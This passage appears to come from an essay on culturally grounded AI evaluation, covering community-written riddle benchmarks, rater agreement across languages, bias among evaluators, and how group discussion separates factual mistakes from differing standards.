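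Communities can also decide the questions and correct answers themselves. For *CulturalRiddles*, each community chose two of its ten topics, such as bath etiquette in Japan, and a second native speaker checked every riddle. But a community usually meant one or two volunteer writers. About 40 percent of the 76 people who answered a survey afterwards had used AI to brainstorm, so a model's assumptions may have influenced a few of the questions meant to expose them. Native speakers also disagreed with one another in some communities, with agreement ranging from κ = 0.59 in Ukrainian to 1.00 in Luganda.

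An evaluator can be useful without being neutral. Everyone's background shapes their judgments, so changing evaluators replaces one bias with another. The Xichangana raters can't say whether a story is good for everyone, but they can tell a health service in Maputo whether it would seem right to people like them there. A score from one group is misleading when it is reported as "agreement with humans" without identifying the group.

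A second objection is that some disagreement is just error, and respecting every view would protect mistakes. One of the African stories mentioned *umxhentso* as a food, but it is a traditional dance of the AmaXhosa, so a judge who accepts the story is wrong by any standard. The convenience store example is harder because it involves both fact and taste. Chinese raters probably know more about whether the meals are fresh, but whether a fresh meal from a shop makes a good dinner depends on what people like.

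A rating from 1 to 5 doesn't include a reason, so it can't show whether a disagreement comes from a factual mistake or from different standards, but a conversation can. In the group discussions about the African stories, raters explained their scores to one another and could keep or change their interpretations. If an American rater increases her score after learning that the shop's meals are fresh, her first score was based on a mistake. If she accepts the fact and still wouldn't want to eat there, the two groups have different standards, and a developer should report both.

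Local raters can also share a blind spot. The Indian woman who read the wedding letter never noticed that "arranged" had a second meaning, while the American saw both. Groups that include an outsider may find errors that neither kind of rater would find alone. The outsider can help without knowing the right answer, as long as she asks about what the others take for granted and they can tell her whether it matters.
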